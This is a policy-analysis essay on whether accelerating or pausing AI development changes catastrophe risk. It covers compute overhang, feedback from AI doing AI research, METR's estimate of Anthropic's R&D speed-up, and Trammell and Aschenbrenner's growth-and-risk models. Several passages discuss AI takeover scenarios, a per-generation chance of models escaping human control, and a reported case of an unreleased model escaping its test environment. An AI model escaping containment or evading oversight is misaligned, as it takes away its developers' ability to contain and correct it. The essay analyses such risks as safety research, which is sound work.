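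AI probably fits that description, but so do nuclear weapons, which they count as a failure of restraint. Restraint did not prevent countries from building nuclear weapons, but it probably limited how many did. About eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have them, although many more could, and South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. Training advanced AI is more like enriching uranium than writing encryption software in that it requires rare equipment and a great deal of electricity. But a finished model, like other software, is a file that a thief can copy.

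How long a restraint needs to last depends on its purpose. Rules that collapse after five years fail to prevent a technology permanently, but they may last long enough for someone to finish a piece of safety research.

Critics of the essay also reject the idea that people's control over technology must stay as weak as it has been. Luke Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose to develop some technologies before others. Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that humanity isn't very good at acting together now, but thinks it is getting better and could one day choose its technologies deliberately. That may not happen before transformative AI arrives.

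According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic similarly argues that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and it wants a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down together and verify that the others had done so.

### What builds up while development waits

A joint slowdown might delay AI by less time than the slowdown lasts. If governments banned all training runs larger than today's for two years, factories would still make chips and data-centre companies would still install them. Researchers would still find more efficient methods by experimenting on smaller models. Nobody would be allowed to combine the new chips and methods in a large training run, so the best model that people had the means to build would get further and further ahead of the best one that existed.

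This unused stock is the *overhang*. When the ban ends, developers use it all at once. Capabilities that would have arrived over two years might arrive within a few months.

Past growth gives a rough idea of how large the jump could be. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a leading model, has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. By a common estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so developers need only a third as much compute to reach the same capability. Multiplying the two growth rates gives the growth in *effective compute*. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold in one year and 225-fold in two.

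Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. Some researchers find that efficiency grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. Another estimate, which counts improvements throughout the training process, is tenfold.

| Assumption | Training compute, growth per year | Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
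| Low | 4× | 1.5× | 36× |
| Middle | 5× | 3× | 225× |
| High | 5× | 10× | 2,500× |

Even the middle row probably exaggerates what would build up during a ban. The world's total stock of AI chips grows only about 3.3-fold a year, or 11-fold in two years. For training compute to grow faster than that, developers would have to use a larger share of the world's chips for a single run, or run them for longer. Methods might also improve more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements help only very large models, and researchers couldn't test ideas on such models during a ban.

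Chip production also responds to demand. Manufacturers build factories because AI companies order chips, and AI companies can afford those chips partly because better models attract customers and investors. If companies couldn't train better models, they would probably order fewer chips, though they would still need some to run their existing models. A ban on training better models would reduce orders more if everyone expected it to last than if it might end soon.

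An overhang also doesn't put AI ahead of where it would have been without the ban, as long as the ban doesn't make chips and methods build up faster. People would have had two extra years before the dangerous systems arrived, but then less time to react as capabilities jumped. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how they would have used the extra years and the reaction time they lost.

### Rushing now to avoid a jump later

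Some people argue that the overhang is a reason to go faster. If developers always use most of the world's chips to run the smartest AI available, they say, there are few spare chips, and no single discovery can suddenly produce thousands of powerful new AIs. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticises Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for using this argument in 2023 and then rushing to build far more computing hardware. Building more chips removes the scarcity the argument relies on, though Altman's conduct doesn't make the argument itself wrong.

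The supplement also argues that a steady supply of chips need not lead to steady results, because intelligence may have thresholds. Human intelligence evolved from ape-like intelligence gradually, over many generations, but still too quickly for other species to adapt. An AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might be just clever enough to find much more efficient software, and the same chips could then run a thousand such systems. There seems to be plenty of room for improvement, since a modern data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, while a human runs on about as much power as a large light bulb.

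Training also takes far more computing than running a single copy of the finished model. Once training ends, the developer can use the same machines to run many copies. So even a developer that had used every available chip for training would have a large overhang when it finished.

The model of backfire risks suggests that extra money could even make takeoff faster. It treats AI capability as the result of spending, efficient hardware and efficient software, and takeoff begins when the three together reach a certain level. If developers get there sooner by spending more, they will have made less progress on software, so more software improvements will remain to be found. AI systems that do research can find those improvements quickly, because changing a program doesn't require a new factory. A larger budget also means a larger training computer, which can run more of these systems as soon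 as training ends.

In the model's example, developers use up the room for extra spending three times as fast before takeoff. This raises the top speed of takeoff slightly, from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year, if only the leftover software improvements are counted. When the extra AI researchers are included, it more than doubles, from 24 to 52. The author chose several of the inputs arbitrarily and warns that the model may be wrong in important ways, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

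A reader pointed out that the model sets a fixed limit on how much developers could spend, but in reality the limit rises as companies make more chips. Waiting therefore leaves a larger stock of chips that someone could suddenly use, so the model underestimates the benefit of using them early.

The same model gives a reason to oppose some kinds of pause. A ban that stops software research while spending continues also leaves more software improvements for AI to find later. Speeding up software research would instead make takeoff slower, though takeoff might start sooner.

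### When AI does the research

If AI helps to build better AI, a push today might lead to further gains, because a slightly better model helps researchers find a slightly better method, which leads to a better model again. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when these gains would grow from one round of development to the next and when they would fade.

His answer is a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. For example, if one more unit of AI capability could make research 30 percent more productive, but only half of that benefit passes testing and makes it into the next model, the real gain is 15 percent. If the next unit of capability is also 20 percent harder to achieve, the reproduction number is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75. When research is very fast compared with the length of a development cycle, an initial lead in capability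 is multiplied by about this number in each cycle. After ten cycles, about 6 percent of the lead remains if the number is 0.75, and the lead is about six times as large if the number is 1.2.

But a lead can grow in capability without growing in time. If the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is, a world that gets one week ahead stays about one week ahead. The gap in capability widens because each week brings more progress than the last. For the same reason, the critic of Anthropic was probably wrong to expect a three-month lead to grow just because AI speeds up AI research. This feedback is more likely to keep a lead from fading, because it makes progress depend more on AI and less on things that take a fixed amount of time, such as building power stations.

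A push can move later dates much more than earlier ones if it strengthens the feedback. Burtsev's baseline, which has no feedback, reaches human-level AI after 24 years and superintelligence, AI far beyond human level, after 96. With weak feedback, where the reproduction number never reaches 1, those dates come forward to about 21 and 74 years. With stronger feedback, where the number rises above 1 for a while, they come forward to about 13 and 25 years, or about 11 and 71 years earlier than in the baseline. Burtsev chose these feedback strengths to illustrate the possibilities, not to predict dates.

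In his basic model, more money and more researchers speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Sharing methods can change it for the field as a whole. Three laboratories that each have a number below 1 can have a combined number above 1 if they learn from each other's discoveries. In one of his examples, laboratories that share freely go from human-level AI to superintelligence in under three years, even though they put in 20 percent less effort than the baseline. Rival blocs that share less take about four and a half years, even with 20 percent more effort. So a published method could have a more lasting effect than a large investment, at least if other laboratories can use it to improve their own research.

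Developers have to train and test each new model before it can help to build the next, which limits how quickly any of this can happen. If a cycle takes six months and the reproduction number is 1.5, a lead in capability can't double in less than about ten months, however many researchers a company has. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that the most extreme scenarios, in which capability heads towards infinity by a particular date, would require the length of each cycle to shrink rapidly towards zero.

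### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback with real data. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep getting faster without any more people, chips or other outside help. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score.

By their estimates, gaining one point on the index takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency, which takes about 15 percent more research effort. So the acceleration sustains itself if each new point makes research at least 15 percent more productive, enough to produce the next point.

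They then estimate the actual figure from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. More recently, Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure may well be lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A survey of technical workers elsewhere found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling would be only about 4 percent per point.

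This is weak evidence that the threshold is far away. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit from each point has been rising. The threshold is uncertain too. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If it grows tenfold a year instead, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7, so 9 percent would be enough. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

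The speedup could also stall, because AI might accelerate one part of the research while another stays slow. If two steps of a process take the same time and AI makes one of them instant, the process still takes half as long as before. The Next Web reports that Claude already writes code so quickly at Anthropic that the people who check it have become the bottleneck. Chips could be another bottleneck. In 2024, about 90 percent of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development went on experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. A thousand extra AI researchers would have to share the chips used for that work.

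AI might also improve quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but slowly at choosing which questions to study. Progress on the easily checked tasks could then accelerate without much effect on the wider economy.

### The pace in 2026

AI has become more useful for research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems reproduce the results of published papers. In 2024 they succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and fifteen months later they had nearly solved the test. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could work for at least 16 hours, close to the longest time METR's tests can measure. But Burtsev warns against treating rapid progress as proof of self-sustaining feedback, since money and people can also produce rapid progress.

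More direct evidence comes from inside the companies. Anthropic announced in September that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). However, Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't show how much faster research goes, and at that time Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

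In November, an outside review by METR did find that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR based this on interviews with staff and on internal data, including results from unreleased models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR's central estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of doubt, METR gave a range from 1.3 to 3.

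METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, and thought that growth in computing power did not explain it. This is the best evidence so far that the feedback has become strong enough to matter, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would continue without more people and chips. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant, and METR concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training new models. METR saw signs that this might soon change, and expected that the pace could rise further by default.

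The estimate could be too high or too low. It relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. But if AI takes over more of the research, a figure based on the past year will be too low for the next. Outsiders can't easily judge between these possibilities because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that publishing exactly what had caused the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

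## When going faster changes only the date and when it changes the odds

If a push on AI has a lasting effect, so that human-level AI and everything after it arrive a year early, the chance that humanity ever suffers a permanent catastrophe could rise, fall or stay the same. The effect depends on whether the danger comes from the passing of time, from the technology people have, or from the speed at which they gain more.

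### Skipping a year

The usual argument for progress is that life gets better as science, wealth and moral standards improve, so reaching each stage a year sooner makes every later year a little better. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Ord points out that this argument ignores humanity's eventual end, which may or may not also come a year sooner.

Suppose a year of human life at today's level is worth 1 unit, and a year at the level humanity reaches by its end is worth 10. If the end has a fixed date, because the sun burns out or an asteroid hits, then advancing progress by a year replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 10, a gain of 9 units. But people might cause the end themselves, for example by inventing a weapon cheap enough for anybody to build. Advancing progress by a year would then bring that invention forward a year too, so humanity would lose the year worth 1 and gain nothing.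 Ord compares this to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps improving, because the listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

This loss doesn't appear in models with an endless future, because there is always another, better year to bring forward. Ord compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt is always passed on and never comes due.

He doesn't say which kind of end is more likely. In the example, the extra year at the end is worth ten times the year lost, so the advance is worth it on average if there is even a 10 percent chance that the end has a fixed date. An AI takeover would come earlier if progress sped up, because it would happen at a certain stage of technology rather than on a certain date.

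In his longer chapter, Ord shows that the value of an advance doesn't grow with the length of the future. Whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, moving everything forward by a year exchanges one present year for, at most, one final year. The value of changing the odds of survival does grow with the length of the future. If humanity would otherwise have a million years ahead of it, reducing the chance of losing them by a tenth of a percentage point is worth a thousand years.

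Others had distinguished reaching the same future sooner from reaching a different one. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argued that what matters most is the general path our descendants follow over the very long run. According to the EA Forum entry *Speeding up development*, he distinguished changes to that path from faster development and from ordinary short-run benefits, such as curing a child's blindness. The entry adds that faster development might itself make a change of path more or less likely, and that this could be the most important effect of speeding up.

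Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, came to a similar view by considering the limits of growth. If growth continued at 1 percent of its present rate for 1 percent of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10^140 times as much as the whole of modern society. He concludes that progress must level off, and that reaching the plateau earlier would not make people who live long afterwards any better off. If people in 1800 had been given the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been a much nicer time to live, but the same later events would have followed a hundred years sooner. Ord replies that an extra year on the plateau could still be worth a lot if humanity had spread to many worlds by then, but he agrees that avoiding an early end could matter more.

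### Does the effect wash out?

The longest argument in the comments on Ord's essay was about whether anything done today could affect the far future. One reader pointed out that the measurable effects of programmes such as health campaigns fade within a few centuries at most, and found it very implausible that an advance made today could still matter when humanity ends.

Ord answered that, unlike a health campaign, his thought experiment puts the whole world a year further along, and the date alone doesn't determine how well people will live in the year 3000. That seems right for his thought experiment, but real efforts to speed up progress are more uneven, and more of their effect may fade.

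Another reader showed that the argument doesn't require history to be deterministic. Suppose the danger in any year depends only on how advanced the world is, and everything else is chance. A world that jumps ahead loses whatever would have happened between the old level and the new one, and then has the same prospects as any other world at the new level. The jump still seems to be a pure loss.

But the reader then noticed a mistake. A world that doesn't jump might destroy itself before it reaches the higher level, and the jump removes that danger. Suppose the skipped year carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction. Skipping it loses one year but removes a 0.1 percent chance of losing everything afterwards, so it is worthwhile if the rest of the future is worth more than a thousand years like this one. For anyone who hopes for a future of millions of years, avoiding that danger matters far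 more than losing a year. Ord mentions the same possibility in his chapter, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model starts from it.

### Less time at each level of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk, where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. They count only catastrophes that people cause, since natural ones are rare (by one estimate, a less than 1 in 870,000 chance per year).

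The chance that humanity survives forever is exp(−X), where X is cumulative risk. If the hazard is 0.2 percent a year for 50 years and then disappears, X is 0.1 and the chance of survival is 90.5 percent.

The same total can be added up by level of technology instead of by year. At each level, the risk is the hazard there multiplied by the time spent there, and a society moving twice as fast spends half as long. If h(A) is the hazard at technology level A, and s(A) is the speed at which society passes through that level, then

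X = ∫ h(A) / s(A) dA.

Speed appears only in the denominator, so going faster can only lower X. If society gets through those dangerous 50 years of technology in 25 years, X falls to 0.05 and the chance of survival rises to 95.1 percent. X falls even if reaching the riskier levels sooner raises the yearly hazard for a while.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner put rough numbers on a fuller version. They set today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year and let it grow by 2 percent a year, in line with technology, until it peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving from today onwards is then about 65 percent. If the world jumped ten years ahead, it would skip about 0.011 of cumulative risk, which would raise its chance of survival by about 1.1 percent, or roughly 0.7 percentage points.

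That is a small benefit for ten years of progress in everything, and a one-off 1.1 percent chance of catastrophe from the leap itself would cancel it. Advancing by a single year avoids only about a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. On these figures, someone who wants AI a year sooner to escape other dangers has to believe that losing a year of preparation raises the chance of an AI takeover by less than about a tenth of a percentage point. If the other dangers came to 1 percent a year, that limit would be about one percentage point. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous the world is without advanced AI.

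### Standing still

State risk makes a permanent halt to progress look very dangerous. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a century, and four-fifths of it comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals. Halting all progress would immediately lower the hazard to 0.8 percent a century, but it would stay there. After 100 centuries the chance of catastrophe would be about 55 percent, and it would keep rising towards certainty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly hazard might then be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If such setbacks kept recurring, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

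A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* wasn't convinced, arguing that if risk is low now but would rise enormously before falling, staying put might be better than pushing on. The answer depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose the choice is between staying in a world with a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending each year, which would last 100,000 years on average, and pushing on with an even chance of dying before reaching permanent safety. Staying put is better for someone who cares about the next thousand years, but not for someone who cares about the next billion.

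In these models, an inevitable catastrophe can still be very remote. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent in the first year, half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on. The total grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually, but humanity would still have about an 87 percent chance of being alive after a million years. If faster progress made the hazard fall with the square of the number of years, the chance of catastrophe over all time would be only about 1.6 percent. Yet for the first few thousand years, the odds of survival would be quite similar in the two cases.

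Few people who want to slow AI down want to stop all progress forever. Slower progress would still get past the period of high risk, so these results about stagnation are only a limited argument against slowing AI down.

### When the danger is in the step

Treating AI risk as a state risk, which grows with time spent exposed to it, already assumes that speed helps. In *AI acceleration*, his article on the paper, Pethokoukis gives the example of developing AI safely in ten steps and argues that taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to AI risks. But if the danger lies in taking each step, finishing sooner doesn't in itself reduce it, because society still takes all ten.

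The economist Chad Jones compares risky innovation to Russian roulette. Suppose each new technology is one pull of the trigger on a revolver with 100 chambers and one bullet, and the player spins the cylinder before every pull. Ten pulls leave about a 90 percent chance of survival, whether they take five years or 20. Stopping after five pulls leaves about a 95 percent chance. If the risk comes from each technology and not from how quickly it arrives, as Jones assumes, slowing down doesn't change the chance of survival, but giving up the later technologies would raise it.

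*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a commentary on an earlier version of the Aschenbrenner model, suggested letting risk depend on the rate of technological change. But it cautioned that ideas in academic papers don't harm anyone directly, and that a civilisation could know how to build nuclear weapons without ever building them. On this view, what matters is how fast people put ideas into practice. The gap between developing a technology and putting it into practice may be smaller for AI, since a powerful system could do harm while its developers were still testing it.

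The December 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner covers both kinds of risk with a single number, zeta (ζ). The hazard per year is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ, while the time spent at each level is still inversely proportional to the speed. Cumulative risk is the product of the two, so it is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1.

For example, suppose the chance of catastrophe at the baseline speed is 10 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.105. Doubling the speed throughout multiplies the cumulative risk by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1.5, the cumulative risk rises to 0.149 and the chance of catastrophe to about 14 percent.

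| Value of ζ | Chance of catastrophe at half speed | At baseline speed | At double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| 1 (Russian roulette) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 19% |

Going faster changes the date and nothing else only if ζ is exactly 1. The claim that speeding up AI merely brings the same future forward is therefore very precise, and it would be a coincidence if it were exactly true. It could still be nearly true, in which case the change in risk would be small.

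### Which value fits AI?

Nobody has measured ζ for AI, but an example can show what it means. Suppose each new generation of models has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control when developers have had a year to study the last one, and that this time is then cut to six months. If the chance per generation stays at 1 percent, ζ is 1. If it rises to 1.4 percent, ζ is about 1.5, and if it doubles to 2 percent, ζ is 2. If it falls to 0.7 percent, ζ is about 0.5.

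The risk from each release would stay at 1 percent if no amount of searching beforehand could reveal the dangerous flaw. It would rise if developers would have used the extra six months to find and fix flaws and train people to notice problems. Several new systems arriving together might also interact in ways that nobody had tested. Governments can fall behind too. If a law takes two years to pass, four generations of models come out in that time at the faster pace, compared with two at the slower one.

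The chance per generation could fall if much of the danger came from waiting. Gan argues that models already in use might cause a disaster in any given month. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also happen while the world waits for better AI. A shorter wait leaves less time for any of these.

Most people probably believe in some mixture of these risks, so whether going faster is safer depends on the proportions. Suppose part of the cumulative risk is state risk, which halves when the speed doubles, and the rest has a ζ of 1.5, so it rises by about 41 percent. Doubling the speed then lowers the total only if state risk makes up more than about 45 percent of it. If ζ for the rest is 2, state risk has to make up more than two-thirds. If the rest is Russian roulette, which is equally risky at any speed, any amount of state risk makes going faster safer.

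For AI takeover, a value above 1 seems more plausible than one below 1, at least at today's pace. Developers can study a model only once they have it, and the main fear is that they won't notice its faults in time. The answer is less clear for all permanent catastrophes together, because a world without advanced AI has its own dangers.

### Richer societies buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add to the model a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the danger, for example by banning risky products or paying for a system that detects pandemics early. They argue that growth makes such sacrifices more attractive. A family with one good meal a day will not give up half of it for a slightly safer world, but a family with three houses might well give up one, because the third adds little to their lives and they have a great deal to lose by dying.

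The result is a "Kuznets curve" of risk. Economists use that name for the finding that pollution often rises as a poor country industrialises, then falls once its people are rich enough to care about clean air. Existential risk similarly rises with technology at first, then falls as society spends more on safety. Faster growth shortens the dangerous period and brings forward the time when people are willing to pay for protection. Even expecting faster growth can help, since a better future is worth more effort to protect today.

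In their example, the hazard doubles when technology doubles, and falls to a quarter when society halves its consumption as a share of what it could consume. So if technology doubles and people spend all the gain on safety, their consumption stays the same and the hazard halves.

Whether they will choose to spend enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Humanity's chance of surviving forever is above zero only if doubling a person's consumption more than halves the value to them of one more dollar. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a doubling cuts this value to about 35 percent of what it was, which is in line with common estimates in macroeconomics.

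*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds the data consistent with societies putting more weight on safety as they get richer. But most of that effort protects people from ordinary dangers, such as unsafe cars and dirty water, which voters can see. The planner in the simulation also spends nothing on existential safety until the hazard peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this result is unappealing, and say a small change to the model would remove it.

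Policy can even make faster progress safer when ζ is well above 1. With the simulation's numbers, an acceleration lowers transition risk if ζ is below 5 and society has already started paying for safety. In the earlier example with a ζ of 1.5, doubling the speed raised the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 14 percent. If the planner responds optimally and the value of the future is held fixed, the chance falls to about 6 percent instead.

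This assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works this way because the same samples can catch a leak from any laboratory, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula exaggerates the benefit of shared safety measures. In AI, a good method for detecting deception might work on many models, but somebody still has to test each new model, and testing two at once takes twice as many people.

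### Who is the planner?

The model assumes a planner who cares about everyone and controls everything that affects the risk, but no such person exists. When Aschenbrenner shared a first draft of the model in a 2019 forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected in the comments that fear of rivals can drive dangerous spending however rich societies become. The United States and the Soviet Union paid for thousands of nuclear warheads, which a single planner for the whole world would never do, because each feared the other. Getting richer mostly let them afford more.

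If Shulman is right, wealth doesn't reliably bring safety when countries or companies are competing. A rich government may be willing to give up a lot of consumption to avoid a catastrophe, but still accept the risk of one to keep an enemy from getting ahead. Shulman and Elliott Thornley have also argued that governments spend far too little on preventing existential catastrophes, even by the standards of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which gives little weight to the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this work and accept that poor policy could weaken or reverse their result, but they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefits of growth.

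*The Economics of p(doom)* accepts that people would probably spend more on safety as the danger grew, unless something such as a lack of coordination stopped them, but it applies this result only to an economy where humans are still in charge. Once AI systems make the decisions, a richer economy no longer means that people can buy more safety. The Kuznets curve can therefore help with AI takeover only if the risk starts to fall before humans lose control.

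Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their paper isn't an argument against regulating dangerous technology. In their model, growth lowers risk largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. They cite the investor Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* appeared in 2023, as someone who might be read as disagreeing. Pethokoukis allows for targeted regulation, but he ends his article on the paper by warning that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". The model supports this warning only if slowing AI means slowing progress in general, and if governments can be trusted to buy safety when they can afford it.

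### When safety keeps its own time

The other main condition is that everything affecting risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. Technology makes the world more dangerous, while separate policies and tools make it safer on a fixed schedule that doesn't change when the technology accelerates.

Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year. Safety tools would divide it by the square of the time elapsed, but technology raises it. If technology grows with the square root of time, the hazard falls quickly, and the chance that catastrophe ever happens is about 2 percent. If technology grows with time to the power 1.5, the hazard still falls, but too slowly. The chance of catastrophe is then about 17 percent in the first century and 46 percent in the first thousand years, and catastrophe is eventually certain. The starting hazard is invented, but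 Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove the general result that this kind of acceleration can reduce the chance of survival from well above zero to zero.

If risk depends only on technology and its speed, starting the takeoff a year earlier without speeding it up leaves the danger during the takeoff unchanged for any value of ζ, because AI still passes through each dangerous level at the same rate. The earlier start can only change the risk in the years before the takeoff. People who fear an earlier start must therefore believe that progress in safety depends at least partly on the passage of time, not just on advances in AI. The mathematics can't settle whether they are right, because that depends on how safety work is done.

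Going faster can be dangerous even if safety work doesn't progress on its own schedule, since a ζ above 1 is enough. One reason ζ might be above 1, though, is that safety researchers can't work twice as fast just because everyone else does.

### Will the dangerous period end?

All these gains from speed depend on humanity being able to reach a safe state. Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Ord have suggested that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a brief period in which it can destroy itself and has not yet learned to avoid doing so. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this as a once-in-history period in which civilisation will either secure stability or perish.

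The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people have mostly asserted this without defending it. Technology has made the world more dangerous for at least eighty years, and it isn't obvious why the trend should reverse. If it doesn't, avoiding one catastrophe achieves much less than it seems to. Suppose the risk is 10 percent in every century. Humanity would then complete about nine more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to ten.

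Thorstad's objection weakens the case for hurrying to safety. It also weakens the case for treating a small extra risk from AI as a permanent loss, since humanity would probably have lost its future anyway.

The Kuznets curve is an attempt to answer Thorstad by giving an economic reason why the danger would fall. He criticised the version in an earlier draft, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model survives his criticism. The model shows that a time of perils could follow from ordinary assumptions about wealth and safety, but not that we are in one. In the 2020 version, Aschenbrenner had found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy adds enough to the risk and research yields less and less.

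The simulated period of danger is also much longer than most people who worry about AI expect. With the numbers from the 2024 paper, the hazard eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Less than a tenth of the remaining cumulative risk comes before the peak. The model therefore doesn't support the view that advanced AI will either destroy humanity or make it safe within a few decades. Anyone who holds that view needs a separate argument that AI would reduce the danger much faster than ordinary growth does.

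### The safest speed

The conclusion has become more qualified since the first drafts. In 2020, Aschenbrenner wrote that faster growth raises risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. In a 2024 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that acceleration typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. In the December 2025 version, they instead look for the growth rate that carries the least risk. Below that rate, faster progress increases both consumption and safety.

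If danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, faster growth adds transition risk but reduces state risk, according to a passage from the new version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). In that case, the safest rate is finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

For instance, suppose that at today's speed state risk adds 0.04 to cumulative risk and transition risk adds 0.01, and that ζ for the transition risk is 2. Doubling the speed halves the state risk and doubles the transition risk, so each adds 0.02 and the total falls from 0.05 to 0.04. At four times today's speed, the total is back to 0.05, and at higher speeds it exceeds today's. The safest speed is twice today's. If the two starting figures were swapped, the safest speed would be half of today's. The safest speed is above zero in both cases, so a government can't tell from that fact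 alone whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

The paper argues against stopping everything and against assuming that the present is safe. 2PM, a business newsletter, reads it as showing that caution should mean steering progress, not slowing it. That doesn't follow, because slowing down lowers the risk if the world is already moving faster than the safest speed.

The safest speed may also differ between AI and the rest of the economy. World growth of 2 percent a year could well be too slow, since faster growth would bring wealth and better medicine that help with many dangers, and would still leave people plenty of time to adapt. Frontier AI is moving far faster than that, and much more of its danger seems to come from new systems that nobody understands yet. A person could consistently want faster growth in general and slower progress at the frontier of AI.

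## Whether safety work keeps up when AI arrives sooner

The main reason to think that faster AI makes a takeover more likely is that people would know less about alignment when powerful AI arrived. Developers who can identify and correct an AI system's goals have a good chance of fixing a problem before the system acts on it. Some of the research they need takes years, even with the help of very capable AI. If powerful AI arrives a year earlier but that research does not, developers will know less about how to control the same system.

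How much this matters depends on how much of the progress in safety needs calendar time, and how much comes with better AI.

### What takes time, and what comes with better AI

Some research has to happen in order. Researchers can't fix the faults in a lie detector for AI models until they have tested it, and they can't test it until somebody has trained a model that lies. Ten times as many people could run ten such projects at once, but they couldn't finish any one of them ten times sooner. Some tests are also slow. If a fault appears only after an AI agent has worked on its own for several days, each attempt to reproduce it takes several days.

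Training people and building institutions also take time. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 will probably finish around 2032. A government that wants AI inspectors has to pass a law, hire them and let them learn from their first mistakes. The companies are still working out their own procedures. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document a frontier model's safety before they continue its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. OpenAI would like these documents to eventually be as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but treats that as a distant aim because each new level of AI capability brings unforeseen complexity.

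Other inputs to safety work become available as AI improves. Nobody could study how chatbots flatter their users until there were chatbots that people wanted to talk to. Newer models can also do some of the research, by reading papers, writing code and running experiments. If stronger AI comes a year early, this help also comes a year early.

Money and attention for safety work only partly keep up when AI arrives sooner. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. If that model had come a year sooner, the escape and the extra resources would probably have come sooner too. But anyone OpenAI hired as a result would still have needed time to learn the work.

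Better models help safety work only if researchers have time to study them. A faster takeoff shortens that time, so researchers may miss faults they would otherwise have found. An earlier takeoff doesn't shorten it.

### A year early, in numbers

Suppose the chance of an AI takeover would be 20 percent if AI capable of one arrived on the default date, and that progress in safety halves this chance every five years. If all of that progress needs calendar time, AI that arrives a year early misses a fifth of a halving, which raises the chance to 20 × 2^(1/5), or about 23 percent. If half of it needs calendar time, the chance is about 21.4 percent. If none does, the chance stays at 20 percent, because what developers would have learned by the default date also comes a year early.

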